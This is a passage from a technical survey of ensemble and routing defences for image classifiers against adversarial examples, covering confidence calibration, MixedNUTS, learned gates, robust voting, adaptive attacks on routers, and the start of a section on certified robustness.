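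The correction gives no such assurance under attack. A temperature fitted to clean images doesn't account for attacked ones, and it is the same for every input. With two classes, scaling can't change how a network's confidences rank across images, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking only slightly. So an undefended network that is more confident in its mistakes under PGD than in its correct answers will probably remain so after scaling.

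In the earlier three-class example, no rescaling of the defended model's logits could route both images correctly. Raising the undefended model's temperature doesn't work either:

| Temperature of the undefended model | Clean image goes to | Attacked image goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 3.6 | Undefended | Undefended |
| About 3.6 to 8.7 | Defended | Undefended |
| Above about 8.7 | Defended | Defended |

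No temperature sends both images to the right model, and the middle range sends both to the wrong one.

Fitting the temperature to attacked images doesn't help much either. If a network is confidently wrong on nearly all of them, the best temperature is very high, which flattens its probabilities on clean images too. The router would then send almost every query to the defended members. An undefended member would have to be trained differently to lose confidence only when it is attacked.

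### Training a model to lose confidence under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original in the direction of an attack. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with high confidence everywhere within the perturbation bound. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the network's robustness often ends just outside the bound because nothing in this training determines what it should do there.

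Their method makes two changes. The first is to the attack. Instead of lowering the probability of the true class, it raises the probability of the most likely wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

This attack looks for the confident mistakes that matter most to a scheduler. The second change is to the target that the network learns. For an attacked image, the target is a blend of the true label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes,

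$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \, e_y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},$$

where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the true class. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the target flatten out quickly. With ten classes, a perturbation one tenth of the way to the bound gives the true class a target of 0.41. Halfway to the bound, the target is 0.101, barely above the 0.1 that a uniform distribution would give. Half of each training batch is clean, so the network still learns to be confident on ordinary images.

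At test time, the system rejects any input on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is low enough to keep 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. Each figure for an attack is the error rate among images that the attacker could get past the threshold.

| Training | Clean, no rejection | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | $L_\infty$, 0.06 | $L_2$, 2 | $L_0$, 10 pixels |
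|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial, half clean | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

The first row confirms that thresholding an undefended network's confidence is useless against an attacker who maximises it. The confidence-calibrated network is nearly as accurate as the normal one on clean images, and it resists kinds of attack it wasn't trained on much better than the adversarially trained network does. But it does slightly worse than the adversarially trained network at 0.03, the bound used to train both, and it collapses like the others at twice that bound.

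These figures deserve some trust because Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted an error on an image if any attack succeeded. Most of the attacks aimed to raise confidence. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, while all the attacks together produced 39.1%. Testing with only that attack would have understated the error by about 15 points.

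Stutz and colleagues use their training to reject suspicious inputs, but a pool could use it to decide when another member should answer. The accurate member should receive this training. In the three-class example, if the training cut the accurate member's confidence on the attacked cat image from 0.99998 to 0.40, the pool would use the answer of the defended model, whose confidence is 0.65. Training the defended members this way instead would make routing worse, because it would lower their confidence on attacked inputs, where the pool should choose them.

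The SVHN result gives a rough idea of how well this might work. The rejection threshold was about 0.6, so an attacker had to reach about the confidence needed to beat a defended member that was 0.6 confident. The worst-case error was 39.1%, so the attacker would still win fairly often, and CIFAR-10 would probably be harder to defend.

### A second output that estimates the true label's probability

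A scheduler can also use a score other than confidence. In Synergy-of-Experts, Cui and colleagues give each member two output heads. The predictor head produces class probabilities. The evaluator head, a linear layer on the same features, produces a number $g(x)$ that estimates the probability the predictor gives to the true label. The scheduler returns the answer of the member with the highest $g(x)$.

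This is a much better quantity to route by than ordinary confidence. In the three-class example, the true label is "cat" both times:

| Image | Undefended model's probability for "cat" | Defended model's probability for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9995 | 0.84 |
| Attacked | 0.00002 | 0.65 |

A scheduler that knew these values would route both images correctly. Raising confidence in a wrong label would only lower an undefended member's score. But nobody knows the true label when a query arrives, so the evaluator has to estimate the value from the image.

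Cui and colleagues considered a conventional mixture of experts, in which a separate gate learns which model handles which part of the data. They argue that this suits fixed kinds of data but not adversarial examples, which depend on the models the gate selects from. They therefore train the evaluators alongside the predictors, in two phases.

The first phase attacks the members one at a time:

1. PGD computes one adversarial version of each training image against each member, so a pool of $M$ members produces $M$ versions.
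2. Every member classifies every version. Each evaluator learns to match the probability that its own predictor gives to the true label.
3. The predictors then learn from the attacked images, but the member that already does best on an image learns the most from it.

For the last step, the training minimises a smooth version of the lowest loss in the pool:

$$\hat{\ell} = -\sigma \ln \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\ell_j/\sigma}$$

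Here $\ell_j$ is member $j$'s loss and $\sigma$ controls how sharply the training favours the best member. If $\sigma$ is 1, three members with losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 get 69%, 25% and 6% of the update. The idea is that only one member has to classify an image correctly if the scheduler can find that member, so the others can use their limited capacity on other images. The others still get a small share of the update because training only the best member would risk one member taking over all the images.

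The second phase attacks the whole pool. At each step, PGD finds the member with the highest evaluator score and moves the image to worsen that member's prediction. The selected member can change between steps, so the attack can find images that fool every member without being the worst case for any of them. The predictors and evaluators then train on these images.

Cui and colleagues also offer a proposition that the member with the highest confidence performs best. This is true by definition, because they use "confidence" to mean the probability of the true label, $p_y$, and "best-performing" to mean having the lowest loss, $-\log p_y$. The proposition doesn't cover the evaluator's estimates, which are all that the scheduler has at test time, or the largest class probability, which Morphence uses.

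The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. Each system trained and faced attacks at the same bound. At a bound of 0.03, close to 8/255, the results were:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| MoRE | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| ADP | 85.4% | 40.8% |
| DVERGE | 79.7% | 41.1% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 80.2% | 47.8% |

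The other four are earlier ensemble defences. Synergy-of-Experts led by 6.7 points under attack, though ADP was 5.2 points more accurate on clean images. When Cui and colleagues attacked the evaluators as well as the predictors, its accuracy fell only to 45.6%. Its lead was much smaller against attacks transferred from other ensembles. In the harder of the two transfer tests, where a system had to classify 30 attacked versions of an image correctly, it scored 75.1% and MoRE scored 74.4%.

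These results are promising for learned scores but don't settle whether such a score can route a mixed pool. All the members train on attacked images, so there is no undefended group to avoid. The systems differ in both training and selection, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from the evaluators. PGD alone is also a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Other schedulers use an estimate of uncertainty. Dynamic ensemble selection, for example, picks a new subset of members for each query, and could pick those with the lowest uncertainty. This would work only if the estimate stayed informative under attack. One common estimate is the entropy of a model's probabilities. On the attacked cat, the undefended model's entropy is about 0.0003 and the defended model's is 0.86, so choosing the lowest entropy selects the undefended model, the same mistake the most-confident rule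 makes. Letting several chosen members vote helps only if most of them are right.

### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, doesn't select a member at all. It runs one undefended model and one defended model and takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{und}} + \alpha\, p_{\text{def}}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

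Unlike an undefended model's margin, a defended model's margin helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones even under attack, and the method relies on this difference.

Bai and colleagues therefore discard the undefended model's confidence by setting its temperature to 0, which gives its chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This gives more weight to the model's less confident correct answers on clean images, and barely changes its weight under attack, because its confidence there was already near 1. An attacker can still change the undefended model's label, but gains nothing further by raising its confidence.

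This makes it easy to work out when the defended model decides the answer. Suppose an attack has made the undefended model choose a wrong class $j$, while the defended model still gives the true class $y$ the highest probability. The mixed probabilities are

$$p_{\text{mix},j} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\, p_{\text{def},j}, \qquad p_{\text{mix},y} = \alpha\, p_{\text{def},y}.$$

The true class wins if $\alpha\,(p_{\text{def},y} - p_{\text{def},j}) > 1 - \alpha$, or

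$$p_{\text{def},y} - p_{\text{def},j} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The left side equals the defended model's confidence margin when $j$ is that model's second choice, and is larger than the margin when $j$ is any other class. A margin above $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is therefore always enough for the true class to win, and in the worst case it is also necessary.

On the attacked cat, the defended model gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.24, a margin of 0.41. The undefended model's one-hot output is "dog". The result depends on $\alpha$:

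| $\alpha$ | Margin needed | Mixed "cat" | Mixed "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.54 | dog |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 | cat |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the defended model would need a margin above 1, which is impossible. At $\alpha = 1$, the undefended model has no effect.

The same threshold can also cause errors on clean images. If the defended model wrongly chooses "dog" with a margin of 0.5 and the undefended model correctly chooses "cat", the mix at $\alpha = 0.75$ could return "dog". A good $\alpha$ must therefore set the threshold above most of the defended model's margins on clean images that it gets wrong and below most of its margins on attacked images that it gets right.

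### Widening the gap between right and wrong answers

The two sets of margins overlap, so Bai and colleagues transform the defended model's logits to pull them apart. Temperature scaling would treat confident and unconfident outputs alike, so they use a nonlinear transformation instead. It has four steps:

1. Standardise the logits for each image to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant $c$, then push negative values towards zero with a smooth function called GELU.
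3. Raise the size of each value to a power $p$, keeping its sign.
4. Multiply the results by a constant $s$.

The power has the largest effect, since a power above 1 shrinks values below 1 and enlarges those above it. In an invented example, an image with one clear winner has standardised logits (1.4, −0.5, −0.9), and an image where two classes compete has (0.8, 0.6, −1.4). With $c = -0.3$, $p = 4$ and $s = 3$, and with negative values replaced by exactly zero for simplicity, the margin rises from 0.68 to 0.96 for the first image and falls from 0.09 to 0.06 for the second, while the predicted labels stay the same.

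Bai and colleagues choose the constants using clean images that the defended model gets wrong and attacked images that it gets right. They minimise the share of these clean images with a margin above the threshold, while keeping a chosen share $\beta$ of the attacked images above it. With $\beta$ at 98.5%, the mix should keep nearly all of the defended model's robustness. Searching 512 combinations takes under ten seconds on a laptop. Attacking 1,000 images to get the margins takes about an hour on one graphics card for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet.

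For each dataset, they took the most robust model on RobustBench and a strong undefended model trained with extra data. On CIFAR-100, the mix gained 7.86 percentage points of clean accuracy over the best defended model and lost 0.87 points under attack. If all errors are equally bad, it gives higher overall accuracy unless attacks make up more than 90% of queries. The gains were smaller on the other datasets, as these relative changes in error rate show:

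| Dataset | Change in clean errors | Change in errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −28.53% | +4.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | −31.72% | +1.52% |
| ImageNet | −12.14% | +2.62% |

Bai and colleagues attacked the mix with a version of AutoAttack that they had strengthened and adapted to it. A one-hot output has no useful gradient, so a standard gradient attack could fail for that reason alone and make the mix look safer than it is. Their attacks get around this problem.

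An earlier method from the same group trains an extra network to set the mixing weight for each image. With the same two models on CIFAR-100, it gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.95 points under attack. It has higher overall accuracy than MixedNUTS when attacks make up less than about 41% of queries, although Bai and colleagues present MixedNUTS as the better balance of clean and attacked accuracy. MixedNUTS is the better choice for a defender who cares much more about attacked queries than clean ones, or who doesn't want to train another network.

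### Learned gates

*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) trains a network to set the mixing weights for a larger pool. It starts with nine small networks: one trained on clean images, four on FGSM examples of varying strength, and four on PGD examples with varying numbers of steps. A small gating network takes the image and assigns each of the nine a weight $w_i(x)$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the networks' logits. This is a soft gate, because every network contributes to every answer.

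Adding logits carries a risk that one-hot outputs avoid. If an attack gives one network very large logits for a wrong class, that network can dominate the sum even with a modest weight, so the gate has to learn to give it almost no weight. But Meymani and Razavi-Far also retrain all nine networks together with the gate, on a mix of clean and attacked images. The initially undefended network therefore gets adversarial training too, and may no longer be so easy to fool.

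On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 91.19% accuracy on clean images and 64.2% under PGD at 8/255 with 100 steps and three restarts. A single PGD-trained network of the same design reached 87.99% and 58.05%. The attack used gradients through both the gate and the nine networks, which is the right way to attack such a system.

The PGD results, however, are hard to believe. Undefended networks kept between 37% and 46% accuracy in the same test, though a working PGD attack at this bound should reduce accuracy to nearly zero. The single PGD-trained network scored 41.46% under FGSM at 0.03 but 58.05% under PGD at almost the same bound, and a 100-step attack shouldn't be so much weaker than a one-step attack. The PGD attack was probably weak or misconfigured, and there is no AutoAttack result to check it against. The FGSM results are more favourable to the mixture, with 74.76% accuracy at 0.03, but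 its networks were trained on FGSM, and a one-step attack is a poor measure of robustness.

The experiments also do not show whether the gate routes well. Meymani and Razavi-Far suggest that the gate spreads its weight more widely under strong attacks, but they measure only the accuracy of the whole system, so the gain could come from the joint training or from having nine networks.

### Outlier-resistant voting

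A few extreme outputs can also dominate a plain average. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine five networks with a geometric median, which is the set of probabilities $q$ with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs $p_i$:

$$\hat{q}(x) = \arg\min_q \sum_{i=1}^{M} \|q - p_i(x)\|_2$$

Suppose three of five members give "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while an attack fools the other two into giving "dog" a probability of 1. The average is 0.42 for "cat" and 0.58 for "dog", so the ensemble answers "dog". The geometric median is exactly (0.7, 0.3) however confident the fooled members are, because more than half of the members give those probabilities, so the ensemble answers "cat".

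The protection disappears if the attack fools most of the members in the same way. An outlier-resistant vote also limits an unusual member's influence whether an attack has fooled that member or it is the only one that is right. In a Morphence pool with one undefended member and nine defended ones, the median would usually follow the defended members. It should do so under attack, but on clean queries the pool would lose the undefended member's extra accuracy.

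Sadig and colleagues also tried an average that gives more weight to members that were more robust on validation images. They attacked the members one at a time with three of AutoAttack's four attacks and measured how often the attacks succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.03, the attack success rate was 48.31% with the geometric median and 46.00% with the weighted average, compared with 60.10% for an older weighted ensemble. The rate was 96.56% for the single-network baseline, but that comparison is unfair because the attacks on the baseline were computed on the baseline itself.

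The two CEAR figures don't isolate the effect of the voting rule either. Only the networks behind the weighted average trained with a different amount of noise for each member. It is also somewhat unclear which rule the code applies, because Sadig and colleagues define a geometric median but describe its cost as that of averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That would be a very different rule, because a single member could veto the true class by giving it a probability near zero. An attack on all five networks at once would be a much better test of either rule.

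### What each method needs

The methods also differ in cost:

| Method | Retraining | Networks run per query | Data for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None | All members | Clean held-out images |
| Confidence-calibrated training | The accurate member | All members, if used for routing | Clean images, if it also rejects inputs |
| Synergy-of-Experts | All members, in two phases | All members, each with a small extra head | None beyond the training set |
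| MixedNUTS | None | Two | Clean images and attacked copies of them |
| Soft gate | All nine networks and the gate, about 240 GPU-hours | All nine and the gate | None beyond the training set |
| Outlier-resistant voting | All five members | All five | Validation images for the weighted version only |

Like the most-confident rule, the routing methods have to run every model in the pool on every query. MixedNUTS can add relatively little computation if the undefended model is small compared with the defended one. In the best case Bai and colleagues report, it needs about 25% more computation than the defended model alone.

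MixedNUTS is the most practical of these methods for a defender who already has one good defended model and one good undefended model, and it was tested against a stronger attack than the other ways of combining outputs were. It would help less with a pool like Morphence's on CIFAR-10, where the defended members classified only about half of the PGD images correctly. If an attack fools the undefended model, the mix can be right only when the defended model is right, whatever the choice of $\alpha$ or transformation of the margins.

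## What happens when the attacker targets the routing itself?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker computed adversarial examples on one model and submitted them to the whole pool. Such an example may fail only because the router happened to send it to a different member. An attacker who knows about the router can look for an input that fools a member and also makes the router choose that member. Ensembles and detectors have mostly done badly when researchers attacked every part of them at once.

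### Two conditions at once

Write $r(x)$ for the member that answers query $x$, and $h_i(x)$ for the label that member $i$ gives. An attack on the pool succeeds if, for some member $i$, there is a change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad r(x+\delta) = i, \qquad h_i(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

A transfer attack computed on member $i$ optimizes $\delta$ for only the last condition. If that $\delta$ fails against the pool, a slightly different one might still meet all three. The pool's accuracy under a transfer attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy under an adaptive one.

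Under the most-confident rule, the two conditions on the member merge into one. The pool returns the class with the largest probability anywhere in the members' outputs, so it is wrong exactly when

$$\max_i \max_{k \neq y} p_k^{(i)}(x+\delta) \; > \; \max_i p_y^{(i)}(x+\delta).$$

The left side is the highest probability that any member gives to a wrong class, and the attacker can raise it through whichever member is easiest to fool. The same change to the input that fools an undefended member also makes the router select that member.

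The attacker can also lower the right side by making the defended members less confident, without changing any of their labels.

A gate like the one in Morphence-2.0 gives the attacker a choice of two routes. An attack succeeds if

- the gate's score stays below $\tau$ and the undefended group answers wrongly, or
- the score reaches $\tau$ and the defended group answers wrongly.

The gate also excludes the defended members from the confidence comparison on the first route. Morphence-2.0's CIFAR-10 pools have only one undefended member, so once an image passes the gate, the attacker only has to change that member's predicted label, whatever its confidence.

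In the earlier example of two RobustBench models, one query in ten is attacked and the gate diverts 5% of clean queries. The pair is then more accurate than the defended model alone only if the first route rarely works. If attacks on the defended model still trigger the gate, the pair becomes less accurate once the first route works on more than about 30% of the attacked images that the defended model would get right.

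### Why a hard choice hides gradients

The pool's output is $F(x) = f_{r(x)}(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the whole-number index of the selected member. A tiny change to the image usually leaves $r(x)$ the same, so the gradient of $F$ is the gradient of that member. It carries no information about how close the image is to being routed to a different member.

Suppose a gate has a threshold of 60 and an image scores 55. A gradient attack on the pool computes the same next step as it would if the image scored 10. If that step raises the score to 62, a defended member takes over and the loss drops. The attack then follows the gradient of the defended member, which is much harder to fool. A small change in direction might have kept the score below 60, but the gradient contains no information about how to find it. The defender records a correct answer, so the pool looks stronger than it is.

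Averaging probabilities can hide gradients too. If one class leads a single rival by $d$ logits and has probability $p$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when the classes are tied, but only 0.00005 when $p$ is 0.99995. A very confident member therefore contributes almost no gradient, even if a modest change to the image would flip its label.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) measured how much these effects distort tests of ensembles. It studied defences that train several networks to have different weaknesses, and identified two problems for standard attacks. The way an ensemble combines its outputs can hide the gradient, and the members' gradients can partly cancel when added. The paper's attack gives more weight to members whose errors would most change the ensemble's answer, and stops attacking members it has already fooled.

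One of their experiments used three adversarially trained networks and combined them in three ways. The dataset was CIFAR-10 and the perturbation bound was 0.03:

| Combination | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Under MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.67% | 55.35% | 39.97% | 38.24% |
| Averaged probabilities | 83.78% | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| Summed logits | 83.74% | 44.69% | 42.70% | 42.63% |

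The vote is more than ten points better than the other two methods when tested with PGD but more than four points worse when tested with MORA, so a defender who used only PGD would have picked the weakest of the three. Like the one-hot outputs in MixedNUTS, a vote has no useful gradient, and a smooth approximation didn't give PGD enough guidance.

AutoAttack came close to MORA in that experiment, but it can also overestimate an ensemble's accuracy under attack. Eight networks from GAL, one of the defences that Cui and colleagues used for comparison, had a published accuracy of 56.31% at a bound of 0.01 with averaged probabilities. AutoAttack reduced it to 37.46% and MORA to 27.44%. When Yu and colleagues summed the logits instead, the AutoAttack and MORA results were within about 0.2 points of each other, which suggests that averaging caused most of the earlier difference. PGD still overestimated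 accuracy by 23 points with summed logits, so averaging wasn't the only cause of overestimates.

MORA wasn't tested on ensembles that select one member. Selecting by confidence probably hides at least as much gradient information as the methods it was tested on, since only the selected member contributes a gradient. Selection is also easier to exploit, because fooling one member is enough if that member is the most confident, whereas averaged ensembles of eight could fail with only three members fooled.

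### Ensembles built to expose attacks

Some ensembles treat low confidence or disagreement as a sign of an attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combined defences against attackers who knew everything about them.

The first was an ensemble of specialists for MNIST, designed by Abbasi and Gagné. One general classifier handles all ten digits, and each specialist handles only some of them. Abbasi and Gagné chose the subsets by recording which digits a network most often confused under FGSM attacks. The ensemble's confidence is the share of voting classifiers that agree on the winning label. An ordinary attack should fool some specialists and not others, so confidence should fall and the system can reject the image.

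He and colleagues looked for images that the general classifier and every relevant specialist would assign to the same wrong digit. They picked 100 test images at random and succeeded on every one that the ensemble had classified correctly. The ensemble classified the resulting images with its highest possible confidence. The changes had an average $L_2$ size of 2.50, or about 0.09 per pixel if spread evenly.

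The attack needed changes 81% larger than an attack on a single network, but this figure may overstate how much the ensemble helped. The single-network figure seems to come from attacks that accept any wrong label, while the attacks on the ensemble had to produce a randomly chosen one, which is harder. The ensemble was also weaker against the attacks it should have resisted best, those whose target was a digit often confused with the true one. The average change for these 33 images was only 1.86.

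The second defence, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, and flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. He et al. again succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, their adversarial examples had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so a gate using that score would have rated the attacked images as more normal, on average, than the real ones. Reducing the number of colours removes gradient information, but the attack could use the other two versions and then check the result on all three.

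For the third, they combined three separately designed detectors and flagged an image if any of them did. This resembles a gate, but it rejects images instead of rerouting them. They treated the classifier and detectors as a single classifier with an extra class for flagged images, so one objective covered both fooling the classifier and evading the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the average change to an image rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but a person still could not see it.

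The combination added so little partly because attacks transfer between detectors. Two of the three detectors are neural networks, and the third measures how densely the training data fills a region. Images made to evade one of the neural networks also evaded the density detector at least 92% of the time. Images made to evade the density detector evaded the neural networks only about 20% of the time, so the detectors did differ, but not by enough.

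*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about detectors used alone. It examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, and all ten failed once the attack's objective took the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner questioned whether adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural images, and Morphence-2.0's gate depends on such a difference. SSD is newer than their study, so the result isn't direct evidence against it, but it is a good reason not to trust a detector that nobody has attacked directly.

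### A router tested with its route held fixed

A recent system routes by disagreement and reports encouraging results under attack. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, built a two-layer ensemble for CIFAR-10, which they call a logifold. The first layer has sixteen networks: eight trained normally and eight specialists trained on weakly attacked images. The router measures how much these $K = 16$ networks disagree:

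$$J(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p_a \log_{10} p_a .$$

Here $p_k$ is the list of class probabilities from network $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these lists. $J$ is 0 if every network gives the same output, and about 0.30 if half are certain of "cat" and half of "dog". When $J$ is at or below a threshold, the system uses the first layer's average as its answer. Otherwise it sends the image to a second layer of four networks, which were trained on images that the first layer had passed on.

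Jung and Lau acknowledge that a disagreement score misses attacks that make all sixteen networks confidently choose the same wrong label. In that case, $J$ is close to 0 and the router keeps the image in the first layer. They hope a varied set of networks will make such shared mistakes rarer.

Their main attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For each image, they noted which layer handled the original and attacked that layer throughout, even if the altered image would have moved to the other one. They then ran the final image through the complete system. The table compares the routed system with a plain average of all its networks:

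| Attack | Plain average | Routed system |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.95% | 63.02% |
| A chosen wrong label | 29.17% | 48.76% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from another model | 89.31% | 86.06% |

The two systems behind the 39-point lead in the first row faced different attacks. The attack on the plain average used the gradient of the complete system, while the attack on the routed system targeted one layer. Whenever that second attack pushed an image across the routing boundary, a layer it had not targeted gave the answer. Much of the 63.02% may therefore come from attacks failing to transfer between layers. In the last row, where both systems classified the same images, the plain average was about three points better.

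In these tests, the complete system also used a disagreement threshold in each layer to mark some answers as reliable. The attack that aimed for a chosen label didn't try to control the routing, but the system still marked 88.54% of images as reliable and got only 43.99% of those right. About half of all the images were therefore both wrong and marked as reliable, and these made up nearly all of the system's mistakes.

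Jung and Lau describe the attack as an approximation to one that can only query the system. They note that access to exact gradients can make it stronger and that holding the route fixed can make it weaker. They do not claim to certify the robustness of the complete system, and they leave attacks that follow changes in the route to future work.

### When a second condition protects the defender

Misleading the router and fooling the classifier it chooses is still harder than doing only one of these. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, make this argument for a router called PROTECTOR. It predicts which type of change an attacker has made, such as one limited by $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance, then sends the image to a classifier adversarially trained against that type. They prove for a simple artificial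 task that the types produce different distributions of images, so a router can tell them apart. They also argue from theory that a change that misleads the router is less effective against the classifier that receives the image.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% against the union of the three types. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines error against the union as the error rate when the attacker picks the worst permitted change of any type for each image. This measure reveals a defence's weakness against any one type, which average accuracy across the types could hide.

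Whether the trade-off matters depends on how much the two conditions conflict and how much room the bound leaves. A simplified calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that fooling a member means moving the image a distance $a$ in some direction, and that the gate flags the image once it has moved more than $b$ in a second direction. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. If $ac \le b$, the shortest change that fools the member also passes the gate. Otherwise, the shortest change that does both has length

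$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 2abc + b^2}{1-c^2}} .$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gate has these effects:

| $c$ | Length needed to fool the member and pass the gate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 3.61 |

The gate adds little difficulty for the attacker unless the two directions are nearly the same. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the modest increase that He and colleagues measured with three detectors.

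Even a large increase in the change required protects the defender only if it takes the attacker past the bound. The average change of 0.18 that beat three detectors is about a tenth of the largest $L_2$ change possible at 8/255, and about a ninetieth of the largest possible at the bound of 0.3 in the Morphence-2.0 tests. The comparison is loose because an $L_2$ attack can concentrate its change in a few pixels, but the attacker of an undefended network clearly has room to satisfy a gate as well. Fooling a defended network, however, often takes nearly the whole permitted change, so a further 12% could put many images out of reach.

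This is why the argument is much stronger for PROTECTOR than for Morphence-2.0. PROTECTOR routes every input to an adversarially trained classifier, so an attacker who misleads the router still has to fool a somewhat robust model. In a mixed pool like Morphence-2.0's, the attacker can mislead the router into choosing a model with almost no robustness. Under the plain most-confident rule, the attacker faces hardly any trade-off, because the change that fools an undefended member usually also gets it selected.

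### The attack missing from the Morphence-2.0 tests

Amich and colleagues didn't search for images that score below $\tau$ and fool an undefended member, which would be the most direct test of their gate. Of their four attacks, they ran only SPSA against the complete system, and it was too weak to test the system properly.

There is good reason to expect the missing attack to work. Most clean images score below the threshold, so the attacker usually starts with an image that the gate doesn't flag. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the gate missed more than half of the CIFAR-10 PGD images, although the attack was not designed to keep their scores low. An attack that accepted less confidence in the wrong label in exchange for a lower score might well pass the stricter threshold too. With a single undefended member behind the gate, the reduced confidence would not hurt the attack.

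The attacker does need some knowledge of the detector. Someone who has its weights can compute the score directly, and someone who doesn't could train a similar detector on the same public images and hope the attack transfers. Among the detectors that He and colleagues combined, this kind of transfer succeeded at rates from 18% to 96%, so keeping the detector secret might offer real protection or almost none. Renewing the pool wouldn't help if every new pool sat behind the same detector.

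A sufficient test of Morphence-2.0 would give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the threshold and the current pool. It would also need to include the following:

- **Both routes.** One attack should try to pass the gate and fool the undefended group, and another should trigger the gate and fool the defended group. An image counts as lost if either succeeds.
- **A smooth stand-in for the hard choice.** The search needs to register how close an image is to changing route. The final image must still go through the real system.
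- **A strong attack that uses only queries.** If it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the routing is probably hiding gradients.
- **A check on the attack itself.** It should reduce an undefended model's accuracy to nearly zero, which the published PGD and SPSA attacks failed to do on CIFAR-10.
- **Several perturbation bounds, including 8/255.** Accuracy should fall towards zero as the bound grows. If it levels off, the attack has probably stalled.
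- **The defended group on its own, under its own strongest attack.** If the full pool does much worse, the undefended members cost more under attack than their better clean accuracy may be worth.

The test should also count the worst result for each image, as in the union test, instead of reporting a separate accuracy for each attack. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the four published CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack range from 44.67% to 75.13%. If all four attacks used the same images, the share classified correctly under every attack could be anywhere from 0% to 44.67%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

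A defence may be unsafe even if it passes its designers' own adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had tried to attack them adaptively, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them. Bai and colleagues adapted their attacks to MixedNUTS, which makes its results more credible than those of Morphence-2.0, but testing by independent researchers would provide stronger evidence.

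## Can a routed ensemble be proved robust?

Passing a test against attacks doesn't prove that a pool is robust. A robustness certificate does, for one input at a time. It is a proof that a model's label cannot change within a given distance of an input. A model $f$ deserves a certificate at $x$ for radius $\epsilon$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon .$$

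A certificate covers only whether the label can change, so a wrong label can be certified too. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that a model labels correctly and has a certificate for. It is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an image whose label can change. A sound certifier may still fail to certify robust images, because exact checks are too slow for large networks and practical methods use approximations.

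One method that works on large networks is randomized smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the copies, and no other label gets more than $p_B$. The certified $L_2$ radius is then

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

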